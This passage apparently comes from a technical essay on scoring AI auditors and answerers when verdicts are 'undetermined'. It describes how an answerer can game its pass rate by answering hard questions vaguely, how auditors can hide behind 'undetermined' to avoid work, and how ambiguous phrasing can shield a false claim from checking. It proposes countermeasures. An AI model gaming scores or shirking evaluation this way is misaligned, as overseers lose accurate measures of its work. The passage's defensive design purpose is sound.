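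If a new experiment could settle the question, the auditor should record a lack of context and note that nobody has the information yet. If the dispute is about where to set a cutoff, the auditor should record an ambiguity. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes words with several meanings from vague words such as "tall", which have one meaning but no exact boundary. "Can the hospital afford scanner A?" may be vague until the board sets a maximum price.

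A supervisor shouldn't score AI auditors on nodes that can't be settled as if there were one right verdict. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, uses agreement among physicians to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. It measures a model's accuracy on the clear cases, and on the ambiguous ones it checks whether the model's uncertainty matches the physicians'.

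### How scoring changes what answerers do

If an undetermined verdict carries no penalty, an answerer can gain by being vague. Suppose a model faces 70 easy questions, on which a clear answer passes 95% of the time, and 30 hard ones, on which it passes 40% of the time. Clear answers to all 100 would give a pass rate of 78.5%. If the supervisor drops undetermined nodes from the score, the model can raise its rate to 95% by answering the hard questions vaguely. Metropolitansky and Larson's fact-checking method has a similar weakness, because it skips a whole sentence if any part is too ambiguous to resolve. A writer could keep a false claim from being checked by adding an unclear phrase to it.

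Counting undetermined nodes as failures removes that advantage but creates others. A guess with a 5% chance of passing now scores better than admitting doubt. An answerer may also over-specify, as in "On 3 March, the software flagged 98 of the 100 scans in folder B", which is easy to defend but gives the parent little idea of how the software will perform on its own patients. Whoever writes the subquestions may avoid hard ones. The rule also unfairly fails a child when its parent left out the context.

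Scoring an undetermined verdict between a pass and a fail is a reasonable compromise. If a pass earns 1 point, a fail earns 0 and an undetermined verdict earns 0.2, an answerer scores higher on average by being clear whenever a clear answer has more than a 20% chance of passing. The model in the example would then answer its hard questions clearly. If the question caused the problem, the supervisor should penalize the parent instead of the child.

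A subanswer can report missing information without being vague. An auditor can check the statement "The trial report does not give the patients' ages" and should pass it if it is true and the child had no other source. The parent may still be undetermined until someone finds the ages.

Auditors can also misuse the verdict, because answering "undetermined" lets them avoid work or blame. Pan and colleagues included 2,855 pairs with a clear winner or identical scores, so a judge that always answered "underdetermined" would have stood out. A supervisor can likewise mix in nodes that someone with full context has already settled. The supervisor can also include copies of those nodes with a crucial sentence removed, to catch auditors who give a definite verdict when they shouldn't.
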